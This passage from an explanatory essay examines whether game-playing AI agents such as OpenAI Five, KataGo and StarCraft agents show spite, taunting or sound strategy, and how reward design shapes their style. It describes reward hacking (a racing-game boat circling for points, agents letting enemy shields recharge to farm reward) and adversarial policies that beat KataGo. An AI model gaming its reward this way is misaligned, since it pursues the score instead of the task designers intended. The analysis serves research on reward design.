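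Frequent buybacks likewise suggest that a human player has lost their temper, but the agent's buybacks had other causes. Sheever saw loyalty in the hero who died trying to help her. People's feelings about the agent could also change within hours. According to PC Gamer, the crowd in August 2018 began by cheering for a "little AI that could" and ended up against the robots, though it had watched the same agent all day.

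### Toying with a beaten opponent

An agent may prolong a game it could finish because its reward is the same for a quick win and a slow one. This can look like taunting, because a human player who did the same would seem to be enjoying the opponent's helplessness.

Suppose an agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no discount for delay. If one move has a 99.8 per cent chance of winning in five turns and another has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning in 60, the agent should choose the slower one. If both chances are 99.9 per cent, it has no reason to prefer either, and tiny errors in its estimates will determine its choice. Its play then looks aimless, and a losing human opponent may mistake this for contempt.

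Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that learned by self-play, often shuffled its pieces or made odd moves in endgames it was certain to win. Its followers called this "trolling". In 2020 its developers added an output that predicts how many moves are left, so that the engine could prefer the shorter of two wins. This fix suggests that the engine had played this way because it had no incentive to win quickly.

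In Go, the corresponding behaviour is giving away points, as AlphaGo did when it was comfortably ahead in 2016. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, gave it a small additional incentive to win by more points, partly to make it more useful to people analysing their games. A program rewarded only for winning gives little indication of which of two winning moves is better.

OpenAI Five was not indifferent to speed, because of its discount factor. With a horizon of 14 minutes, a certain win *t* minutes away was worth

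5e^(−t/14)

points to each hero. Putting off a win by a minute therefore cost about 0.34 points. But an extra minute also brought in gold, which the shaped reward counted. After half an hour, OpenAI's time adjustment had reduced the reward for gold to 0.216 of its original value. At that rate, the delay paid for itself if the agent's heroes each collected about 266 gold more than their opponents in the extra minute. A team that had trapped its opponents in their base might manage that.

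The shaped reward could have taught the agent to prolong a won game, but there is no sign in the results that it did. On 5 August 2018 it beat a team of volunteers from the audience in under 14 minutes, then won its two games against the stronger team in about 22 and 25 minutes, roughly half the length of an even match. Destroying buildings also earned large rewards, and the agent had to destroy several to reach the enemy's main building, so these rewards probably helped keep it from delaying the win.

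JerAx, who was on the OG team that lost to the agent, told LiquidDota that it was willing to do more when it was behind and was "very conservative" in a winning position. His account does not describe taunting. Caution when ahead is what one would expect from an agent protecting a high chance of winning.

### Letting an enemy recover in order to hurt it again

The behavior of some StarCraft II agents looks much crueller. These agents trained in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its designers, told Dharna and colleagues about battles against the Protoss, a race whose units have shields that recharge. The agents could have killed these units, but instead they let the shields recharge, attacked again, and repeated the cycle.

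The designers had rewarded the agents for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and each point of damage earns 1. Killing it at once earns 150. Removing its shields three times, letting them regenerate each time, and then killing it on the fourth attack earns 50 + 50 + 50 + 150 = 300. The reward didn't depend on whether the enemy suffered, so the agents would have treated a wall that repaired itself in the same way.

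The problem was that the reward counted damage without subtracting recovery. The shaping formula given earlier, which rewards changes in the score of a position, would have removed the incentive to let enemies recover. If φ falls by 50 when the enemy's shields grow back, the agent loses 50 points while it waits and regains them when it attacks, so it gains nothing overall. OpenAI Five's reward for health worked in much the same way, because a hero who healed gained points at the other team's expense. An agent with that reward would have had no reason to let an enemy heal.

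Samvelyan and his colleagues eventually closed the reward loophole. Someone who watched only the battles could not have told whether the agents liked hurting the enemy or were collecting points, but anyone who read the reward function could explain their behavior.

### What would count as spite?

*Spite* means paying a cost in order to harm somebody else. The cost matters, because a player who harms an opponent and gains by it may only be looking after itself. A simple way to write a spiteful player's aim is

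V = own payoff − k × other player's payoff

where *k* measures how much the player values the other's loss. A purely self-interested player has a *k* of 0. A player with a *k* of 0.5 would give up 1 point to cost the other player anything over 2.

In a two-sided zero-sum game, the other player's payoff is always the negative of one's own. This gives

V = own payoff + k × own payoff = (1 + k) × own payoff

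Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which choice is best, even among gambles, because their average payoffs are multiplied by the same number. A spiteful player and a self-interested one should therefore make the same choices, so observers cannot tell which kind an agent is from any number of ordinary one-on-one matches, however brutal.

This argument covers only harm to the opponent's result, but a player could also want to humiliate an opponent who has already lost. When several moves win equally surely, such a player would keep choosing the most insulting one, while an indifferent agent would have no consistent preference. Leela's shuffling looked aimless, which suggests indifference.

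Games with more than two sides can reveal spite. Suppose three drivers are about to score 3, 2 and 1 points in a race, and the second could ram the leader and put both cars out. The second driver would lose 2 points and the leader 3, while the third driver would benefit. A self-interested driver would not do this, but a spiteful one would if *k* were above two thirds.

Economists have tested people for spite more directly. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants pay to destroy each other's winnings, and most did. People would fail this kind of test fairly often, which may be one reason they suspect their opponents of spite.

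The test works best when the players will not meet again, because in a repeated game a player can gain by harming an opponent now if that changes how the opponent behaves later. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that took into account how their own actions would change what an opponent learned. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other, these agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and betraying only an opponent who had betrayed them. Agents trained with a later method learned what game theorists call extortion. Both retaliation and extortion can bring in more reward over the whole series of rounds, so neither has to come from anger or greed.

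### The fruit-gathering experiment

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind described an experiment that comes close to a test of spite, although they had designed it to study cooperation. Two agents collected apples, which grew back after a while. Each could also fire a beam at the other, and two hits temporarily removed the target from the game. An agent earned a point for each apple and nothing for hitting its rival.

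The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger networks fired more. The press treated this as important. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* compared the agents to a losing sports team and suggested that the result raised questions about intelligence and aggression.

To see why scarcity matters, suppose an agent can pick at most one apple a second, needs 5 seconds to aim and fire, and removes its rival for 25 seconds.

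| | Apples plentiful | Apples scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Apples that grow per second | 4 | 1 |
| Agent's harvest per second with its rival present | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent's harvest per second alone | 1 | 1 |
| Apples lost while aiming | 5 | 2.5 |
| Extra apples while the rival is away | 0 | 12.5 |
| Net effect of attacking | −5 | +10 |

Self-interest is enough to explain an attack when apples are scarce. When apples are plentiful, an attacking agent loses 5 apples and its rival loses 25, so only a player with a *k* above 0.2 would attack. The agents' restraint then is evidence against spite, and it comes from the same experiment that news outlets called aggressive in their headlines. This restraint is expected, though, because the reward counted only the agent's own apples.

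The effect of network size has a similar explanation. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a larger network can learn it better. In a second game, two agents playing wolves received more reward if they caught their prey together, and larger networks cooperated more. A larger network made the agents better at whatever earned reward, whether that was fighting or teamwork.

### Does training produce hostility by another name?

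One could reply that a program that spends thousands of years learning to weaken, trap and kill its opponents has acquired something that works like hostility, whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that a chess programmer said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The program had no line of code for this, but the remark still described and predicted its play. The statement "OpenAI Five is out to get you" may be accurate in the same way.

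This argument is stronger for OpenAI Five than the fruit-gathering experiment would suggest, because each hero's reward was its own side's gain minus the enemies' average, which is the formula for spite with a *k* of 1. Only one team can win a full game of Dota, so subtracting the enemies' gain hardly matters to the reward for winning. But the reward also covered gold, experience and health, which both teams can have at once. An agent trained on it should give up almost a point's worth of these to make the enemy team lose a point per hero.

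Killing a courier earned about five times as much reward as killing an enemy hero. Each hero lost 2 points when its team's courier died, so after the subtraction each hero on the other team gained 2. With the gold and experience assumed earlier, killing an enemy hero earned each member of the team only about 0.4 points. The designers had good reason to choose these numbers, because losing a courier disrupts the whole team. But an agent trained on this reward would learn to hunt couriers so eagerly that human players might call it vicious.

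Learned habits may also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose agents learned to fire at each other while apples were scarce, and researchers then stopped the training and made apples plentiful. If the agents kept firing, they would harm both their rivals and themselves, which would look like spite to an observer. Leibo and colleagues' comparison does not show whether this happens, because the agents in each condition could learn behavior that suited that condition.

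So "hostile" can fairly describe how OpenAI Five was disposed to act, but its hostility was much narrower than a person's. For every unit, the network received a value indicating whether that unit was on its own team. In the mixed match between commentators, copies of the same network fought on both sides, and each would have protected whichever people it had as teammates. The agent was also frozen, so it could not carry a grudge from one public match to the next.

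Taunting means trying to affect how an opponent feels. OpenAI Five received no information about feelings and earned no reward for changing them. Its training opponents were copies of itself, which did not become angry or embarrassed, so a taunt could never have helped it win. OG's players did taunt the agent during the match. According to The Game Haus, the agent punished them immediately, presumably because they had left themselves open.

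### Could an agent learn to taunt?

An agent that trained against people and could talk to them might learn that taunting them helps it win. Aaron Roth and colleagues (2019) at Carnegie Mellon University had 40 people play a strategy game 35 times each against Pepper, a humanoid robot that praised some of them and belittled the others. Everybody improved with practice, but the people it belittled scored worse than those it praised, even though they could tell that somebody had programmed its remarks. If a learning agent had chosen those remarks and been rewarded for winning, training would have made it insult people more often.

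Language models can write taunts, and their training data contains many written by people. In June 2025, Alex Duffy wrote in the online publication Every about several models that had played Diplomacy against each other. DeepSeek's R1 sent another player the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Duffy called this aggression unprompted. Nobody had asked for that sentence, but the models had instructions to play a war game and negotiate with their rivals, and people who play Diplomacy often write in this style.

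R1's message is also closer to a threat than a taunt. A threat can make a neighbour move units back to defend, which may be more useful than surprise. Cicero, by contrast, often stopped sending messages before an attack, and its filter would probably have rejected a theatrical warning.

In other cases, the scorn clearly comes from the designers. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to the shooting game Fortnite, using a Google language model to generate his replies. Players could recruit him to fight beside them, and he talked down to them, in keeping with his character. Players soon got him to swear, which Epic had not intended and quickly corrected. His contempt doesn't show how a language model behaves when it hasn't been given a character to play.

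To separate these causes, researchers could count the same model's insults when it is given a neutral instruction, told to win at any cost, or told to play a hostile character. They could then tell the model that its opponent is a simple program that cannot read. If the insults continued, they would be a habit of speech, since they could not upset anyone. If they stopped, and returned when the model was told that a person was reading, that would suggest they were meant to upset the opponent.

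## Is the unusual play good strategy or a flaw?

A strong agent can win despite a bad habit. Suppose an agent would beat a certain team in 95 per cent of games, but an odd habit lowers that to 90 per cent. It would still win two games in a row 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent without the habit. A result such as the 2–0 against OG is therefore almost no evidence of whether any single thing the agent did helped or hurt.

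Better evidence comes from testing whether a habit still works against opponents who try to counter it, whether the agent does worse without it, and whether people can use it too.

### Opponents who try to break it

At The International in August 2017, visitors played more than 1,000 games against the one-against-one Dota 2 bot and could use any trick they liked. OpenAI sorted the tricks that worked into three kinds. In *creep pulling*, a player repeatedly met the bot's creeps just as they appeared behind one of the bot's towers and got them to give chase, until dozens were following the player around the map and the bot eventually lost its tower. Other players bought two cheap items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it once, then used their lead to kill it again. The third kind took only skill, with several good players killing the bot in the opening by hitting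 it with three to five attack spells in quick succession.

Creep pulling and the speed items worked because the bot had never encountered them in training, as with Pajkatt's magic wand. They don't show a flaw in its usual style. The spells may show one, because a bot that stands where a skilful opponent can hit it five times is perhaps keeping too small a safety margin against people who aim that well.

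AlphaStar had a similar weakness. In its live match in January 2019, the professional StarCraft II player MaNa repeatedly flew a few strong units into AlphaStar's base and lifted them out when its army returned to defend. The army turned back every time and never attacked, which gave MaNa time to build a better army. He had lost his five earlier games, though against different versions of the agent.

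OpenAI Five's two defeats at The International in 2018 tested its constant attacking more directly. It lost to paiN Gaming after about 51 minutes and to the Chinese team after 45. OpenAI reported that the agent regained some ground against paiN in the middle of the game before losing to a series of strategic pushes. This resembles the style that Berner and colleagues describe from early in training. The agent won in under 20 minutes if its first big fights went well, but it could not recover from falling behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Training later taught it to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind, which suggests that its early way of playing in that position was a weakness. The defeats are weaker evidence, since a third party had chosen the heroes and there were only two games.

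OpenAI opened the final agent to the public for four days in April 2019, partly to find out whether creative play could beat it consistently. The agent won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 of them. Without the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. If any team found a reliable way to beat it, the method did not spread in that time.

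Some teams won more than once, since 29 teams shared 42 wins. The average team played only two or three games. If all teams had played about equally often and had the same 0.6 per cent chance of winning each game, the expected number of repeat winners would be less than one. The repeat winners must have been stronger than the rest, played many more games, or found something that worked. The published totals don't show which. Most teams also had little time to look for a weakness. Even OpenAI's own tester in 2017 lost five times before he found a way to beat the baiting bot.

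The poker program Libratus faced a harder test. Noam Brown recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that at the end of each day, his team gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held. Normally a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost, but Libratus was also changing each night as it computed better replies to the bets they had used against it.

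Another agent can be a tougher opponent than any person. In mid-2019, OpenAI trained a second Dota agent from scratch with the final version of its code. This took two months and about a fifth of the original computing power, and the new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five, the agent that had beaten OG. OpenAI Five was therefore far from perfect, although human teams could rarely exploit its weaknesses. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two agents' habits, which would be informative because a habit that appears in two separate training runs is unlikely to be an accident of one. The two agents did come to judge positions similarly. When OpenAI replayed the first game against OG, later versions of the new agent gave estimates of who would win that were closer to the old agent's.

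### Opponents trained to find a weakness

Researchers can also train an agent, called an *adversarial policy*, solely to beat one opponent that no longer learns. Adam Gleave and colleagues (2020) tried this on simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Their adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of games, usually by crumpling to the ground in a strange posture, after which the runner tended to fall over untouched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the blocker won about 1 per cent of games.

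Strange behaviour can therefore win just by confusing an opponent that has never seen it. Human players facing OpenAI Five for the first time were in a somewhat similar position. If its dives and early buybacks worked only because they were unfamiliar, teams should have done better with each game they played against it, which could be checked in the records of the April weekend.

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beat the Go program KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even though KataGo was set to play far better than any person. Their program did not play Go well in general, but it won by letting KataGo surround a group of its own stones and then surrounding KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo did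 not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

People can use this trick too. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He had learned the trick by taking part in the research, but he used no computer during the games. KataGo's developers then trained it to defend against the trick, but in 2024 some of the same researchers trained new attackers that still beat the improved version most of the time.

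KataGo ignored the threat to its ring of stones because it judged the ring to be safe. Strong Go programs often leave stones in apparent danger, much as OpenAI Five left heroes with little health in fights, and they are usually right to do so. The trick works because that judgement fails in this kind of position. Such rings are rare unless an opponent builds them on purpose, so the trick does not show that leaving stones in apparent danger loses more games than it wins.

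OpenAI Five may have had weaknesses like this. Nobody seems to have trained an adversarial policy against it before OpenAI retired it, and four days of public games are a poor substitute for that kind of test.

### How did Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo?

On 21 July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, completed a 2–1 series win over KataGo through sound play. Pelrine had used a trick to beat KataGo three years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, from September, called Shin the first human to defeat it.

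Shin and KataGo did not play on equal terms. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. He also had five hours of thinking time a game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

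천 (2026) reported in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* that Shin lost the first game heavily after an early move he had not expected. He changed his approach for the second game, choosing an opening with a long, well-studied sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided big fights, secured territory, and did not attack until move 80.

Lantz, in *go lives*, describes the handicap as a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. But an early move is worth many points in Go, and 羊城晚报 put Shin's head start at about 17 points. He won the second game by 4.5, so KataGo gained about 12.5 points on him. In the third game, he started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7. These figures exaggerate the difference in strength, because a player who is ahead often gives up points to stay safe, but they suggest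 that Shin would have lost both games without the handicap.

Even so, the result was surprising. Professionals had done very badly against KataGo with the same handicap, and many people in Go had thought a single win would be a success for Shin. His estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game was 99 per cent, presumably on the assumption that both sides would play equally well, but he had already lost once from such a start. JerAx, the OG player, had made a similar complaint about the odds that OpenAI Five announced.

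Shin won the series by protecting a lead he had been given, so it is poor evidence of a flaw in KataGo's style. It is better evidence of how a reputation affects opponents. 羊城晚报 observed that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones alone, a human opponent is almost certain that it has a reply ready, and so avoids the fight. A program with this reputation can get away with risks that a weaker player could not, and its habits may work partly because opponents are afraid to test them.

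### Does the agent do worse without the habit?

The most direct test is to forbid one habit and see how often the agent then wins. OpenAI's engineers had already written filters that limited which actions the agent could choose at each moment, for instance by removing a spell that was still recharging. They could have added one that forbade buybacks in the first 15 minutes, or attacks by heroes with less than a fifth of their health, and then played the restricted agent against the normal one. If a habit raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, it takes about 2,500 games to be fairly sure of it, because the standard error over that many games is 1 percentage point. A program that plays itself all day can easily play that many games, though human professionals could not.

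The restricted agent would also need more training. An agent that has always been able to buy back has adapted the rest of its play to that option, so a sudden ban would hurt its performance by more than the habit helps. OpenAI saw a similar drop from the opposite change: when it first gave the agent control of buybacks, the agent's overall skill fell.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the habits that surprised people. The closest is a 2017 measurement of the *creep block*, a human technique in which a hero slows its own creeps at the start of the game by walking in front of them. Because the opponent hasn't appeared yet, OpenAI could train the creep block separately from the rest of the bot's play. An improved version raised the bot's rating by one point. On OpenAI's 2019 scale, a bot rated one point higher would win about 54 per cent of games against the unimproved version, though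 the 2017 scale may have been different.

Buybacks are harder to judge. OpenAI Five's rating curve bends around December 2018, when the agent took control of its own buybacks. But within a week of that change, OpenAI also moved the agent to a major new version of Dota. It rated all the agent's earlier versions under the later rules, which put them at a disadvantage. Berner and colleagues think this contributed to the bend, so the curve doesn't show how much the buybacks helped.

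A rule change provides some evidence that near-death play was good strategy. OpenAI said that the extra couriers of early August 2018 had led the agent to develop its high-pressure style. On 18 August the engineers switched to one vulnerable courier per team, and the agent kept training until the following April. The style should have faded if the couriers had been the only reason for it, but the final agent still attacked with heroes low on health. Berner and colleagues credit it with "a very finely-tuned understanding" of when this was worth the risk.

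So attacking at low health probably helped the agent under the normal rules too. But Berner and colleagues were reporting the general sense of human players' comments, and they warn that the agent's style is difficult to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. They do not report how often the final agent attacked at low health, or whether it did so less often than in August.

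Examining a network's internal state can show whether an odd movement had a purpose, though not whether it was good strategy. OpenAI trained small additional networks to predict, from each hero's internal state, whether the hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, rose as they attacked a tower and fell to zero when OG's heroes chased them away. A spectator who saw only the end might have thought the two heroes were wandering, when they had apparently given up an attack. In a later attack, most of the agent's heroes left a tower that was about to fall and chased its defenders a long way. The predictions for those heroes also fell, so the network's internal state had changed along with their movements.

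### Four wards and a burning boat

Some habits have no visible benefit. When OpenAI Five's heroes put four wards in the same spot, the extra ones revealed almost nothing new. The developers guessed that the heroes wanted to free up item slots, which is plausible. A hero can actively use only six items at a time, and the policy could not refuse the wards that a script bought, so placing them was an easy way to get rid of them. OpenAI could have tested this by giving wards a slot of their own. If the heroes had then spread their wards out or kept them for later, the guess would have been right.

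The agent also had little feedback to learn from on wards, because it rarely placed them and got no direct reward for doing so. Any benefit came later, when somebody saw an enemy in time. Training improves the decisions that an agent makes often and that soon affect its reward, so its other behavior is more likely to be accidental. An agent can also miss a good habit for this reason. Berner and colleagues found that after they introduced a new action, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use it and so failed to discover the few situations in which it helped.

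The boat in CoastRunners looked even more foolish, but it was earning the reward its designers had set. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on this racing game, in which players are supposed to finish a course quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the way, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

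This is *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases in which the reward itself is wrong from cases in which an agent gets around a rule that nobody enforced. CoastRunners is an example of the first kind, as are the agents that let enemy shields recharge. The agent that drove the boat in circles had learned its task very well, but OpenAI had given it the wrong task, so it would be misleading to call the result a failure of learning.

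An agent rewarded only for winning cannot go wrong in this way, provided that the game correctly records who won. OpenAI Five could, because it also earned reward for gold, health and other things. Measuring both its reward and its wins after removing a habit would help to separate the cases:

| Without the habit, the agent | Wins less often | Wins as often, or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Earns less reward | Sound play | Reward hacking |
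| Earns as much reward, or more | Useful play that the reward misses | Accident or mistake |

If winning means finishing the race first, the circling boat is an example of reward hacking. The four wards are probably an accident. But for some habits, the answer depends on which opponents the AI is tested against. The August 2017 bait would have counted as good play against that afternoon's bots, but as a mistake a few hours later, after the bots had learned to counter it.

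### Can people use the same tactics?

If a tactic works for people, it can't depend entirely on a machine's abilities or on the quirks of its training opponents. In August 2017, for example, OpenAI's semi-professional tester surprised Arteezy with a strategy he had learned from the bot, although Arteezy was ahead throughout the game. Arteezy said that one other professional, Paparazi, had once used the same strategy against him, but that it was uncommon. So the bot had rediscovered a rare human idea. A single surprise doesn't show that the idea would keep working once everybody knew about it.

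Poker players have had more time to test whether an AI's unusual play is sound. According to Brown, the professionals who lost to Libratus said that its overbets were one of the main things they would take away. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, which is good evidence for the tactic because opponents there can study it and have a strong incentive to exploit it if it is unsound. The main difficulty is choosing the right hands to overbet with, which people can learn from the programs they now use for practice.

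The Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra adopted some of Diplodocus's ideas and rejected others. When attacked, he now pushes for regions that are easier to defend, mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of putting his home territory first, and he looks early for allies who will help him reach them. He told Dharna and colleagues that this was generally effective and helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament. He rejected the full naval opening for Germany, but he values consistent results over a better average, so his choice doesn't show that the opening is bad.

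Go players have changed even their opening moves. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of the second game, was of a kind that teachers allowed only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, says players now consider it reasonable. He also says that AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries and later replaced some with its own. Top players have since adopted several of the new sequences.

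Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) measured the change by examining 5.8 million decisions that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The yearly median of a decision-quality index based on these differences stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 before AlphaGo and was above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. New strategies also appeared in more games, rising from 63 per cent in 2015 to 88 per cent in 2018, and new moves became associated with better decisions.

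The researchers needed a program to judge the moves because professionals as a group can't win more often against each other, even if they all improve. But a player who memorises the moves a program rates highly will score well even without understanding them. The study was also a comparison of periods, not an experiment, so it can't separate the influence of AlphaGo's games from that of the free programs that players began to train with soon afterwards. Still, a sharp rise just after 2016, following decades of little change, would be hard to explain without AI.

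There is nothing comparable for Dota 2. OG won The International again in August 2019, four months after losing to OpenAI Five, and JerAx said the agent had changed his mind about sharing gold, but neither shows that the team copied the agent. A researcher could compare early buybacks, moves between lanes and the gap in gold between teammates in professional replays from before and after the agent's matches, though changes to the game would complicate the comparison. For example, Valve gave every player a courier in November 2019, which might have made professionals more aggressive without any influence from the agent.

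### When copying fails

Even if professionals tried the agent's tactics and gave them up, the tactics might be sound for the agent. Take the attack from the earlier example, which gains 4 percentage points in the chance of winning the match if it succeeds and loses 6 if the hero dies. Suppose that the hero expects to survive with 20 health left. A player whose damage estimates have a standard error of 10 will survive 97.7 per cent of the time, and the attack is worth

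10 × 0.977 − 6 ≈ +3.8

points on average. For a player with a standard error of 100, the chance of survival is only 57.9 per cent, and the same attack is worth

10 × 0.579 − 6 ≈ −0.2

The precise player should attack and the less precise one should retreat. A professional who copied the agent here would lose slightly more than he gained, so he would be right to stop. AlphaStar's large groups of Stalkers are hard to copy for the same reason. Researchers could test whether precision is the obstacle by showing players exact health and expected damage. If players then succeeded with attacks that had failed before, the tactic would be sound and they would only have lacked the information.

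Other tactics fail because they need suitable teammates. One player can't switch a whole team to equal shares of gold, for example.

The fairest test would use a habit that professionals could copy without faster reflexes or their teammates' agreement. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five readily used abilities that take a long time to recharge, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity. Suppose an ability recharges in 100 seconds. A player who always uses it at once can use it 24 times in 40 minutes. One who waits an average of 60 seconds longer for a good moment gets 15 uses, so each has to be worth 1.6 times as much to compensate. If professionals used such abilities earlier for a few months and won no more often, that would be real evidence against the habit, at least in human games.

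## Can designers choose how an agent plays?

Designers influence an agent's style even when they don't mean to, because every extra term in the reward favors some ways of playing over others. They can also choose a style by rewarding it directly, keeping the agent close to human play, or rewarding the agent for what its human partners achieve.

### Rewarding aggression or caution

Blade & Soul is an online role-playing game from the South Korean company NCSOFT, in which two players can fight a duel of up to three minutes. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents for these duels with different rewards. Every agent received 10 points for a win, lost 10 for a defeat, and gained or lost points as the two fighters' health changed, with full health counting as 10. The researchers then added penalties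 for time and for distance from the opponent, and varied how much the agent's own health counted:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each tenth of a second | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a match | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against an agent without style terms | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
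| Games won and lost against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The aggressive agent lost 0.8 points for every ten seconds of fighting, about the same penalty as for losing 8 per cent of its health. The defensive agent had no time penalty, and it gained from an exchange of blows only if it dealt more than one and a half times the damage it took. Its matches nearly always ran to the time limit.

How the styles affected the agents' strength is less clear. All three agents beat the one trained without style terms, but they had also practised against each other, while that agent had practised only against its own earlier versions. The aggressive agent did slightly worse than the other two in that comparison but much better against professionals. In interviews, the professionals said that people need breaks between fights and this agent allowed none. The result suggests that a style that weakens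 an agent against programs can still help it against people, though a dozen games is a small sample.

Style terms like these have to change which policy is best, or a fully trained agent would ignore them. Designers therefore can't use the shaping formula that is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. The agent will sometimes give up a little of its chance of winning for the sake of style.

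In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a longer list of adjustable terms for the fighting game Street Fighter II. The terms cover distance, projectiles, jumping, round length and *special moves*, which are powerful attacks that require an exact sequence of buttons. With defensive settings, the agent stayed noticeably farther from its opponent and fired slightly more projectiles than an agent rewarded only for health. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the defensive agent won.

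They did test the reward for special moves, and the agent trained with it performed about 56 per cent more of them than the same network trained without it. Both versions won 8 of 12 matches against an older agent, so the style did not visibly weaken its play, though a small disadvantage could easily go unnoticed in 12 matches. But the agent had not quite mastered the moves. Its ordinary attacks increased too, and the researchers suspect that it pressed roughly the right buttons repeatedly until a special move came out. The reward counted special moves, so an agent could earn it without the precision that makes them impressive in a human player.

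Style terms can also be specific. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) describes a "counter" agent rewarded for hitting opponents in the middle of their own moves. Such terms are difficult to weigh against winning. In *Diverse Behavior Is What Game AI Needs* (2019), the reward in a commercial online game was a weighted sum of the game's own reward, a term for attacking and a term for avoiding the opponent. An aggressive agent trained in a standard way failed to win. An evolutionary search over several objectives found an agent that was both aggressive and successful, so the first agent failed because of how it was trained, not because it was aggressive.

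### When is a penalty too small or too large?

A penalty can also be too weak to change anything. *Assessing Video Game Balance using Autonomous Agents* (Politowski, Petrillo and colleagues, 2023) describes agents meant to help developers check a game's difficulty, which works best if the agents play roughly as people do. In one of the games, Batkill, the player stays on a single screen and kills bats that fly in. The researchers noticed that people seldom jumped, so they deducted 0.2 points for each jump. They also deducted 0.1 for each attack to discourage pointless ones. The trained agent still jumped and attacked constantly, whether or not a bat was near.

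The other rewards probably explain this. The agent gained 5 points for killing a bat and lost 5 for being hit, so a jump was worth its penalty if it reduced the chance of a hit by more than 4 percentage points. An attack needed only a 2 per cent chance of killing something. The agent also gained 0.2 for facing the nearest bat, enough to cancel the penalty for a jump. Jumping was also useful. When the researchers added it to the hardest version of the game, their longer-trained agent's median score (bats killed minus hits taken) rose from −96 to −40. A much larger penalty would have made the agent look more human, but might also have stopped it from jumping when it should.

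Sony AI met the opposite problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, its agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport (Wurman et al., 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). Sophy earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, which alone would have encouraged it to push other cars aside. Drivers are expected to leave each other room, but there is no exact formula for fault, and stewards judge many collisions case by case.

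The team penalised Sophy for any collision, whoever caused it, and added a further penalty for running into a car from behind. These penalties were not enough on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fast Le Mans track. Raising the general penalty made Sophy very timid, so the team added a separate penalty for collisions that were likely to count as unsporting, such as side-swiping another car on a straight.

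An invented example shows why the separate penalty helps. Suppose overtaking is worth 1 point. A fair attempt ends in contact 30 per cent of the time because of the other driver's mistakes, and a reckless attempt does so 40 per cent of the time. If every contact costs *c*, the attempts are worth

1 − 0.3c and 1 − 0.4c

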